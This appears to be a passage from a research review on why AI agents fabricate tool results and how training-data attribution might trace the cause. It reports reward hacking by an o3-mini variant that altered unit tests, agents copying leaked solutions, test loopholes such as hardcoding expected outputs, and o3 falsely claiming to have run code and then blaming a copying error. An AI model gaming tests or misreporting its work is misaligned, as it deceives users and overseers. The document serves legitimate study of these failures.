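The remedy lowered accuracy on AMC 23, a small set of competition problems, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Shi and colleagues also judged only 87% of a sample of the training problems rewritten by o3-mini to be correctly made. The models declined far more unanswerable factual questions after training, with Qwen2.5-7B going from 1% to 94%. But all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

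The smallest model barely changed, possibly because it rarely wrote "I don't know" during training, which would have left few refusals to reward.

This study is the best evidence that adding impossible tasks and rewarding the model for recognizing them can reduce invented answers. It also includes the control missing from Yin and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained on solvable mathematics invented more tools. To test this directly in agents, researchers could replace 10% of the training tasks with ones where a necessary tool fails, reward accurate reports of the failure, and then count invented tool results.

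### Graders that miss cheating

A flawed grader may encourage fabrication even when it rewards a different kind of cheating. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The grader did not detect changes to the unit tests, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a baseline model almost never tried to.

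During training, the researchers also measured how often each model gave deceptive answers to questions that required tools it could not access. These answers became more common in the model that cheated and less common in the baseline. If the two runs differed only in whether cheating could succeed, this is strong evidence that a faulty grader can cause fabrication. The decline in the baseline also suggests that reinforcement learning does not always increase fabrication.

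A weakness in the comparison is that altering a test and pretending to have a tool are different behaviors. The result shows that learning one can lead to the other, but not how much an agent would fabricate if a grader rewarded fabrication directly.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment that could help answer this, with 103 programming problems whose test cases are deliberately incorrect. A model can pass by exiting before any test runs or by writing the expected outputs into its program. The control version closes these loopholes. Researchers could train one model in each version, ask both to report what they had tested, and check the reports against the log. Because the prompt in the flawed version describes the loopholes, this comparison cannot show how often a model would discover them without help.

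Repairs to larger training runs are harder to interpret because developers often make several changes at once. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a language-model grader was too lenient about invalid tool use, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one set of tasks. The developers strengthened the checks on execution, shortened the rollouts, and gave zero reward to any rollout with a malformed call. Training was then stable for at least 100 steps, but this result doesn't show which changes mattered.

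A different flaw in the same project suggests a way to audit an environment without retraining. The solutions to some programming tasks had accidentally been left where the agent could find them. In one early run, agents exploited these leaks in 12.33% of all rollouts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. A rollout that copied a solution was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to earn a positive reward as the average rollout (42.84/12.33).

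A developer could calculate the same ratio for rollouts that contain an invented tool result. A ratio above 1 would mean that the environment rewarded these rollouts more often than average, so training should make fabrication more common. Agents may fabricate more on easy tasks, which could raise the ratio even if the fabrication did not earn the reward, so the developer should calculate it separately for each task.

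### When the environment is too narrow

An environment can work exactly as intended and still teach an agent a bad habit. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in ALFWorld, then tested it as a customer-service agent. A teacher model scored each token that the student wrote:

A<sub>t</sub> = log p<sub>teacher</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) − log p<sub>student</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>)

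Training makes a token more likely when this score is positive and less likely when it is negative.

After training, the student often acted before it had the information it needed. In one customer-service conversation, it wrote a request for the user's ID and, in the same turn, called the account lookup tool with "sara_doe_496", an example ID from the tool's documentation. The harness doesn't deliver text that accompanies a tool call, so the user never saw the request.

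In 55.8% of 800 test runs, up from 0.5% before training, the student made a tool call that depended on information or permission it had requested in the same turn. The student invented an input to a tool rather than a result, so this is not fabrication as defined here, but in both cases the model fills in something it should have waited for.

The likely flaw was that ALFWorld has no users. An agent there gets all its information by acting, so it never needs to stop and wait for a person. The teacher made this kind of mistake in only 0.38% of runs, so the habit did not come from the teacher.

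Adding customer-service tasks to the training mixture, with a second teacher for them, eliminated the mistake in all 800 test runs. The student's success rate on household tasks barely changed, at 83.4% compared with 85.5%. Adding Python tasks instead helped less. The student included a tool call with 94.3% of its requests to the user after household training alone, 25.6% with Python tasks added and 0.24% with customer-service tasks added. The kind of task added evidently matters more than variety in general.

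The researchers also removed all negative scores from the household training, so the teacher could only encourage tokens. The student still learned the household tasks, succeeding 80% of the time. But in customer service, 88% of its valid calls named nonexistent tools, such as "call_tool" and "action". These calls appeared in 726 of the 800 runs.

Negative feedback may normally stop a model from inventing tools, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. Removing the negative scores also removed most of the feedback, leaving only about 11.5% of its total strength on a sample of training runs. There is also no matching count of invented tools for a student trained with ordinary feedback, whose customer-service performance had already collapsed. A better control would keep both positive and negative scores but reduce their strength by the same amount.

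### Simulated tools as a suspected cause

Real tools can be slow, expensive or dangerous to run thousands of times, so developers sometimes use a language model to simulate them. The simulator receives the agent's call and usually the conversation so far, then writes what the tool might have returned. The harness passes this text to the agent as the tool result.

The quality of the simulation depends on what the simulator has access to. Williams and colleagues used simulated tools to test coding agents on tasks from OpenAI's employees. A second model tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code in which it could execute commands, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The rate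 rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Errors in a basic simulator could affect an agent's honesty. Suppose an agent guesses the name of a configuration file and asks to read it. A real computer would return "file not found". A simulator that does not track which files exist might return plausible contents, and the agent could then finish the task and earn a reward for its guess. The simulator might also fail to record that an earlier command deleted a file. The agent would then get contradictory results and might learn to ignore the contradictions.

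Agents trained on invented results may therefore learn that results can be invented. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing the fabrication rates of agents trained with real and simulated tools. Zhang and colleagues came closest by having a model write its own search results during part of its reinforcement learning, but they did not measure fabrication.

The strongest objection to this hypothesis is that an agent sees only text. If the simulated results are consistent and realistic, the agent can't tell that a language model wrote them and has no reason to treat them differently from real ones. A loss mask also prevents the agent from being directly trained to write them. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for simulators that make frequent errors than for simulated tools in general.

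Simulation could reduce fabrication if the simulator produces timeouts and missing data on demand, because the agent would get more practice at reporting them. Williams and colleagues had their simulator reproduce failures from the original runs because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior.

### An experiment with four versions of one agent

A researcher could test the grader and the tools together by training four versions of the same agent. Two would use real tools and two would use simulated ones. In each pair, one version's grader would read the log and the other's would read only the final report.

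The tasks should involve files, small databases and short programs, which the researcher can both run safely and simulate. The simulator needs access to the same files. Otherwise it might return a different total from the real database, and the grader would mark an agent wrong for reporting that total honestly.

All four versions should start from the same checkpoint and use the same tasks, number of updates, harness and loss mask. The same 10% of tasks should contain a broken tool, so that every version gets equal practice with failure. Both graders should give 1 point for success, 0.3 for admitting failure and 0 for a detected false report. The graders should differ only in the information they receive. If a false report passed the answer-only grader 60% of the time and the log-reading grader 5% of the time, its expected reward would be 0.6 with the first grader and 0.05 with the second,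 compared with 0.3 for admitting failure.

After training, the researcher would test all four versions with real tools, using fault injection and no-tool probes. The table shows how the fabricated share of failures would change from the starting checkpoint under each explanation.

| Suspected main cause | Real tools, log-reading grader | Real tools, answer-only grader | Simulated tools, log-reading grader | Simulated tools, answer-only grader |
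|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Same or lower | Same | Same or lower | Same |
| Answer-only grading | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Simulated results | Same or lower | Same | Higher than with real tools | Higher than with real tools |
| Deployed setting | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The log-reading grader could reduce fabrication whatever its cause, so a fall in the versions trained with it would not by itself support the reward view. A rise in fabrication under the answer-only grader would be stronger evidence. The imitation and deployment views lead to similar predictions here, so the researcher would have to test the starting checkpoint with clear error messages to tell them apart.

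The two flaws might also make each other worse. Suppose the answer-only grader raises fabrication by 12 percentage points with real tools and by 28 points with simulated ones. The 16-point difference is an interaction. It could arise if an unreliable simulator gives the agent more opportunities to make guesses that the grader doesn't detect. An experiment that changed only the grader or only the tools would miss it.

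The researcher would need to train each version several times with different random seeds. If σ is the standard deviation of the fabrication rate between identical runs and d is the difference to detect, the number of runs per version for 80% power is approximately

k = 7.85σ² / d²

This applies to a comparison of the two graders averaged over both kinds of tools. The spread of honest admissions across Feng and colleagues' 20 repeated runs suggests a standard deviation of about 17 points. Detecting a 20-point grader effect would then take six runs per version, or 24 in total. An interaction of the same size would take about four times as many to detect, with about 23 runs per version and 92 in total. The variation may be smaller here, because Feng and colleagues' reward did not depend on honesty.

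Shi and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours to train each seven- or eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. At that rate, 24 runs would take about 19 days on an eight-GPU machine like theirs, and 92 runs would take about 72 days. Training an agent that waits for tools would take longer, so a small research group could probably test the effect of the grader but might struggle to test the interaction.

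## Tracing fabrication to particular training data

Training-data attribution starts from a behavior and estimates which training examples or rollouts caused it. The developer doesn't have to suspect a particular part of the training environment first, as they would to test that part. If this worked for fabrication, a developer could take one false claim, such as "All 14 tests passed", and get a ranked list of examples to inspect, correct or delete.

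Researchers disagree about how often attribution can find the source of a behavior. It has located the source of one harmful habit in a real preference dataset, but it failed on another habit. Much of its apparent success in reinforcement learning comes from confounds. None of these experiments involved invented tool results.

### Retraining without an example

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask what a model would have predicted if its training data had lacked a particular example. For fabrication, the effect of an example z is

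effect of z = F(trained on all data) − F(trained without z)

where F is the fabrication rate. If the rate is 12.0% with the example and 11.9% without it, the example is responsible for 0.1 percentage points.

Directly measuring each training example's effect on fabrication requires retraining the model once per example, and the preference data for the open model OLMo 2 contains 378,341 pairs of responses. A single example's effect would also usually be much smaller than the difference between two training runs with the same data and settings.

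The definition can mislead when the data contain near-copies. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies matter together. If 500 example runs end with an unsupported success report, deleting any one could have almost no effect, while deleting all 500 might greatly reduce fabrication. A practical approach is to rank the examples with an estimate that takes little compute, remove a large group from the top of the ranking, and retrain once.

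### Estimating the effect from gradients

Most estimates that need little compute use gradients. The gradient of a loss has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g<sub>z</sub> be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g<sub>t</sub> the gradient of the loss on a target t, such as a false test report. A lower loss on the target means the model is more likely to write the false report.

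Influence functions estimate what deleting the example would do. According to Koh and Liang, removing z from n training examples changes the loss on the target by about

(1/n) g<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>z</sub>

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It reflects how steeply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the model's parameters move in each direction. A positive result means that deleting the example would make the false report less likely.

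The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of deleting examples and retraining. Language models don't satisfy the assumption. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, because for a model with a billion weights it has a billion rows and columns.

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. One training step on z with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg<sub>z</sub>, which lowers the loss on the target by about η g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>z</sub>. The practical version adds this up over saved checkpoints:

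TracIn(z, t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> η<sub>i</sub> g<sub>t</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>) · g<sub>z</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>)

where w<sub>i</sub> are the weights at checkpoint i. TracIn estimates how much training on z contributed, so every near-copy gets a share of the credit. It doesn't estimate what would have happened without z.

The formula is only approximate for real training runs. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the idealized version unrealistic because it assumes that training uses one example per update and no momentum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few checkpoints can also reduce accuracy.

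### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient on the false report is g<sub>t</sub> = (2, 1). The training data include a shortened run that claims success without any visible test output, an honest report of empty output, and an unrelated mathematics solution. The Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse multiplies the first coordinate by 1/4 and leaves the second unchanged.

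| Training example | g<sub>z</sub> | g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>z</sub> | Cosine | g<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported success report | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Honest report of empty output | (−2, 0) | −4 | −0.89 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated mathematics solution | (3, −2) | 4 | 0.50 | −0.5 |

For the unsupported report, the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on this example lowers the loss on the false report by about 0.3. If the loss was 2.3, the probability of the false report rises from e<sup>−2.3</sup> to e<sup>−2.0</sup>, or from about 10% to 13.5%. If the dot product has fallen to 1 at a second checkpoint, the TracIn score over both checkpoints is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

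The mathematics solution has the highest dot product only because its gradient is long. The cosine divides by the lengths of both gradients, so it ranks the unsupported report first. The influence function gives the mathematics solution the opposite sign, because most of that solution's support for the false report comes from the first weight, and changing that weight sharply raises the loss on the other data. Three reasonable formulas therefore disagree about one of the three examples, and only retraining can show which is right.

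### Finding the source of a habit in OLMo 2

Another approach compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to study how preference training changed OLMo 2. They took prompts that the checkpoints from before and after DPO answered differently, and calculated

v<sub>behavior</sub> = a(p, r<sub>DPO</sub>) − a(p, r<sub>SFT</sub>)

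where a(p, r) is the average activation over the tokens of response r to prompt p. They ran both responses through the supervised checkpoint. Each training pair d got a similar vector,

v<sub>d</sub> = a(p<sub>d</sub>, preferred response) − a(p<sub>d</sub>, rejected response)

and its score was the cosine between the two vectors. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction in which its behavior changed.

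This comparison can reveal changes that nobody was looking for. The researchers computed the scores for random user prompts and random training pairs, grouped those with similar patterns, and read through the groups. After DPO, the model used bold text about six times as often and answered greetings at greater length. It also began to comply with some harmful requests that included a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The supervised checkpoint almost always refused these requests. In the matching training pairs, the preferred response was a harmful answer and the rejected response was a refusal.

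To trace this last habit, they averaged the behavior vectors from 150 prompts and ranked all 378,341 pairs. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected responses, and repeated DPO from the supervised checkpoint. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on 120 other prompts. The rate was 7.63% with the original data.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
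|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity rating by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Chance | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores reduced harmful responses by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs reduced them by only 13%. This is good evidence that the high-scoring pairs included ones that caused the harmful responses.

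A one-point difference between two ranking methods may be due to chance, since random removals alone gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%. The published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate to 4.96%, so the 78% reduction from switching the top-ranked pairs was partly due to switching itself. Every version of the 30,000-pair switch also lowered scores on a grade-school mathematics test, from 72.5% to around 68% or 69%.

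When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the best method was to have a language model rate the responses for toxicity. This worked because the cause resembled the behavior. For fabrication, the equivalent would be to search the training data for claims that no visible tool result supports. Attribution would be worth using if it found causes that such a search missed, or if it cost less. In this study, ranking by activations cost about $30, compared with $500 for the toxicity ratings.

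OLMo 2's developers had sampled the responses from 20 models, so Xiao and Aranguri also looked at which models the responses came from. They removed every pair involving the four models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. The harmful rate fell to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the ranking method. Ranking by the toxicity rating and by the averaged activation vector gave entirely different sets of four models, yet removing either set lowered the rate (to 3.03% and 2.33%). Many source models may have contributed to the harmful behavior, or removing so much data may lower the rate whichever models it came from. A control that removed four random models would have helped distinguish these explanations.

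### Representation gradients and planted examples

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine activations with gradients in a method called representation gradient tracing. Each example gets a signature made of two joined vectors:

h(z) = [ a<sub>last</sub>, ∂L/∂a<sub>first</sub> ]

Here a<sub>last</sub> is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The other part shows how the activation at the first token of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. The influence score is the cosine between the signatures of a training example and a bad response.

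The researchers planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, then checked whether the method ranked them highest. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples contained harmful answers. Between 98% and 100% of the method's 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 11% to 27% for basic TracIn. In another test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained false facts, some giving the symbol for silver as Na. When a model repeated that error, a version of the method that scores individual tokens could identify "Na" in the training example.

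These precision figures are much more impressive than anything in the OLMo 2 study, but the evidence about causes is weaker. Models fine-tuned without the planted examples rarely or never showed the bad behavior, so the planted examples as a group caused it. But the researchers didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. The planted examples also closely resembled the test cases, sharing a trigger word or false symbol, so the method may have succeeded partly by recognizing similar text. Xiao and Aranguri studied a behavior that nobody had planted and confirmed its cause by retraining.

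Representation gradient tracing would need a small change to work on agents. An agent's first response token usually begins a tool call, perhaps dozens of steps before it claims the tests passed. The signature should instead use the first token of the false report and the activation just before it.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to trace

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use a fixed dataset, so it is at least clear what removing an example means. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so removing one rollout from the updates would slightly change the model and therefore the rollouts it generates and trains on in the next round.

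The text of a rollout also doesn't show what it taught. Ignoring refinements that limit the size of each update, the gradient of the loss for a rollout is

−A ∇log p(rollout)

where A is the advantage. Two word-for-word identical false reports push the model in opposite directions if the grader accepts one and rejects the other. Activation similarity calculated from the text alone would give both the same score. An honest report can even contribute to fabrication, because a negative advantage makes honest reports less likely. A developer who searched only for false statements would never find that cause.

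In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study one round at a time to avoid the problem of changing data. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so a version of TracIn can score each recorded action. They found that the actions most harmful to learning tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In a simple navigation game, for example, some bad moves had large positive estimates. A grader that accepts a false test report makes a similar error.

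Looking at only one round can give the wrong answer, though. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a training sample by removing it, continuing the run with newly generated data and comparing the final models. In a spacecraft-landing game, some samples looked harmful in the short run but improved the final model.

They also derived an estimate that follows a sample's effect through later updates. In two simulated robot tasks, they removed groups of samples, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22 for their estimate, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, so even the better estimate was only weakly predictive. The test covered two rounds of training, while a tendency to fabricate might develop over hundreds.

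### A planted habit in BehaviorTrace

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), independent researcher Amit Nautiyal presents BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments that test attribution on a language model trained by reinforcement learning, using a behavior whose cause is known. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten supervised examples and then with 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. A successful attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus.

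A removal test supports the assumption that these rollouts mattered. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, where the bonus was available throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted rollouts. The model's rate of giving the planted answer fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. In one run without the boosted rollouts, the model still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time, so the supervised examples had taught much of the habit.

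Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behavior, matched or beat the best attribution method on two of the three seeds. Of this control's top choices, 39% to 42% had received the bonus, or 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. When the attribution methods ranked rollouts using one gradient per training step, 38% to 42% of their top choices had received it, compared with about 9% by chance.

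The reason is that, under GRPO in this setup, a group of rollouts with equal rewards produces no update, and a bonus for only some of them makes their rewards unequal. Steps with a bonus therefore tend to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model learned something, but not which rollouts trained it to give the planted answer. When Nautiyal considered only early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method scored close to chance. This was unavoidable because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

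He then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. His training logs didn't include the original text, so he used new responses from a saved checkpoint. This introduced another confound, because 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT by that checkpoint, making a response without it unusual for the model. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the model, identified the planted behavior at least as well as every gradient method he compared it with.

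The next table shows the results after he adjusted for fluency. Each figure is the probability that a response with the planted word ranks above one without it from the same group, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Attribution appeared to work with seed 1 but not with seed 0, so a study that ran only one seed could have reached either conclusion. Even the seed 1 result was unstable. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the same checkpoint, the figure for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly different from chance.

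A signal appeared on all three seeds when he took the gradient from only the tokens that spelled QZXBT and compared it with a target made from places where the word occurred in real responses. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With an artificial target that placed the word at the start of a reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The planted word makes up a small part of a long response, so its gradient may be too small to detect when a method scores the whole response.

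This suggests that attribution for agents should focus on the sentence that contains the false claim, and that the target should come from real runs. But the result shows only that gradients for the same word align across real contexts, not that they identify the rollouts from which the model learned the word. Invented tool results also vary far more in wording than a single nonsense word does.

Nautiyal's negative results show that an attribution result well above chance can be unrelated to the behavior, so a study that reports one seed and no control for gradient size should count as weak evidence. His results don't prove that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally, because he worked alone with one small model and one planted word.

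### Causes spread across the data

In the cases so far, a limited set of training examples caused the behavior, but some behaviors may not have such a set. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did this in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

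The DPO data contained no clear examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in just 11 pairs. The researchers then tried the activation method from the OLMo 2 study. Removing as many as 60,000 top-ranked pairs did not reduce the behavior. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without changing the result.

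The cause seems to have been which models wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model to respond more like the preferred writer and less like the rejected one, and the trained model apparently learned to give in more often even from pairs that had nothing to do with giving in.

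Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models with different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates,

ln(s<sub>preferred</sub> / s<sub>rejected</sub>)

explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pairs was even more telling. With the original labels the model gave in 35% of the time, and with the labels reversed it did so 0.6% of the time.

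Even a perfect estimate of each example's effect would help little here, because every effect would be tiny and no short list of examples would explain the behavior. The two studies probably differ because of their data. OLMo 2's harmful compliance came largely from pairs that directly rewarded it, while OLMo 3's sycophancy came from a slight difference between writers that was present almost everywhere in the data.

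Fabrication could come from a concentrated or a diffuse source in the training data. Example runs that claim unsupported success would be a concentrated source. Preference pairs could be a diffuse source if the model that writes the preferred responses fabricates more often than the one that writes the rejected responses, even if none of the pairs involves a tool. A developer could check for this with little effort by giving both models the same no-tool probes and comparing how often they fabricate. If the rates differ widely, the developer could train one model with the original labels and another with the labels reversed to see whether the difference carries over to the trained models.

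### A procedure for fabrication

Before ranking any training data, the researcher needs two checkpoints between which fabrication increased, and the data used to train from the first to the second. For supervised fine-tuning, that includes the loss masks. For reinforcement learning, it includes every rollout with its reward and advantage, so the developer must save these during the run.

The target should come from real fabrications that the researcher has confirmed by checking the log. Each false passage needs an honest alternative in the same context, such as "The test program crashed before running any tests" in place of "All 14 tests passed." The target is D, the log-probability of the false version minus that of the honest one, as in the checkpoint comparison.

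A training step on example z changes D by about −η ∇D · g<sub>z</sub>, so a positive value means the example favors fabrication. Using the difference cancels much of what the two passages share, such as topic and position in the run. The honest version should have about the same length and style as the false one. The researcher should build the target from some of the fabrications and keep the rest for testing.

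For long agent runs, the researcher should score individual passages as well as whole examples. In reinforcement learning, the scores must include the advantage, since it determines whether training made a passage more or less likely. The researcher should compare the resulting ranking with others that don't use the target: random order, gradient size, response length, fluency, and a plain search for unsupported claims. They should also repeat the whole analysis with different seeds and newly generated responses.

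The final test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. The table shows hypothetical results from removing 5,000 examples in different ways, with the same number of training updates each time.

| Examples removed | Fabricated share of failures |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Top-ranked by attribution | 14% |
| Random, from similar tasks | 22% |
| Largest gradients | 15% |

The attribution method appears successful compared with the random control, but removing the examples with the largest gradients works almost as well, so the target may have added nothing. If identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, about four runs per condition would be enough to detect the 8-point difference from the random control. Distinguishing 14% from 15% would take about 250 per condition.

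In reinforcement learning, removing rollouts may not be enough, because a grader that still accepts false reports can train the model to fabricate again. The researcher should therefore check whether the top-ranked rollouts share an environment or a grader, fix the fault there, and retrain.

If removing the top-ranked examples makes no difference, the ranking may be wrong or the cause may be spread across the data. To help tell which, a developer can make larger changes, such as removing everything from one source, replacing the model that wrote the preferred responses, or reversing the preference labels. These tests can't identify a single example as the cause, but they can show the developer which part of the data to replace.

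## What outsiders without lab access can infer

The companies behind the best-known agents rarely share their training data, rewards and checkpoints, so outsiders have to reason from whatever access they have.

| Access | What a researcher can vary | What this can exclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | Nothing | A dropped or failed call, if the harness's log comes with them | Almost every cause in training or setting |
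| API, with tools on or off | Prompt, tools, faults, harness and choice of model | A cause that lies only in one product's prompt or software | Which part of training matters |
| Open weights | Also the chat template, earlier reasoning and further training | Hidden prompts and software on the provider's side | The training stage, unless earlier checkpoints are public |
| Open weights, checkpoints and data | Also single stages and groups of examples | Reinforcement learning as the origin of a habit that existed before it | Whether a closed model learned the habit in the same way |
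| Access granted by the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the variants supplied | Depends on what the developer withholds |

### Reading transcripts

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks, four Claude agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies, "depending on what you think counts". The agents also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A reader could not tell from an email alone whether a false claim came from imitated promotional writing, from a reward for sounding successful, or from an agent that had lost track of its earlier work.

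Outsiders can rule out some causes of a fabrication if they have a log of the whole run, including any earlier sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into summaries that the model treats as fact in later sessions. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. A model that repeats one of these results in the next session is passing on a false statement it was given, but someone who read only that session would probably blame the model for inventing it.

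### Transluce's study of o3

The leading outside study of fabrication is Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The group could talk to the model but could not see its training or its private chain of thought.

Human testers and AI investigator agents produced more than a thousand conversations with o3. An investigator agent is a language model instructed to hold conversations that might bring out a particular behavior. Transluce then screened the transcripts with Docent, its software that uses language models to find patterns in large collections of agent runs.

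In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have checked with a program. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error instead of admitting that it had not run a program.

The 71 transcripts show that the claim recurs. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see it, because the investigators were steering conversations toward this kind of request. Dropped tool calls, a possible explanation in Gurram's evaluation, can't explain the claim here, because o3 had no code tool for the harness to drop calls to.

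Transluce also tested other OpenAI models. o1 and o3-mini made similar claims, and the o-series models made them more often than the GPT models did. Some of the causes that Transluce proposed could affect any language model, including ordinary hallucination, a tendency to go along with the user's assumptions, and a mismatch between training with tools and use without them. Two others apply especially to the o-series:

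- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers may encourage guessing. Pretending to run code might even help the model reach correct answers on some training tasks.
- The software removes the model's chain of thought from the conversation after each turn. If the user later asks how the model got its answer, the model no longer has that information and may make up a plausible account.

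The removal of earlier reasoning could explain why o3 defended its claims so elaborately. It explains the first false claim in a conversation less well, because the model still has access to the reasoning behind that claim when it writes it. The removal is also part of the deployed setting, so OpenAI could change it without retraining the model.

The claims mention laptops and copying errors, which suggests that the models are partly imitating human programmers, whose posts are common in pretraining text. But the GPT models also learned from such text, so something other than imitation probably explains why the o-series makes these claims more often.

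### Why two product lines don't reveal the training stage

OpenAI's system card for o3 states that the company trains o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. This is not enough to conclude that this stage caused the extra fabrication, because the GPT models also went through reinforcement learning, usually with rewards based on human preferences. The two lines may also differ in their starting checkpoints, fine-tuning examples and amount of practice with tools.

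In the made-up table below, three different training histories lead to the same final fabrication rates.

| What differed | o-series after SFT | o-series, final | GPT after SFT | GPT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 14% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 4% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT training removed a shared habit | 15% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

An outsider sees only the final rates, which differ by 10 points in every row. Collecting another million conversations would make those two rates more precise but wouldn't show which of the three histories is correct. A single supervised checkpoint from each model line would be far more useful for telling them apart.

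In the last row, the o-series models fabricate because they did not receive the training that removed this behavior from the GPT models, not because reinforcement learning introduced it. A developer who looked only for a faulty reward in the o-series would not find the cause.

### Working backwards from an API

An API lets an outsider hold more things fixed. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher investigated why newer Claude models were making mistakes with Pi, a coding agent not made by Anthropic. Pi's file-editing tool accepts a list of edits, each with the old text and the new text. Unlike older Claude models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase".

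Ronacher could not reproduce the failure with a fresh request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Strict mode, which prevents the model from writing fields that the tool's definition doesn't allow, eliminated the failures in his tests.

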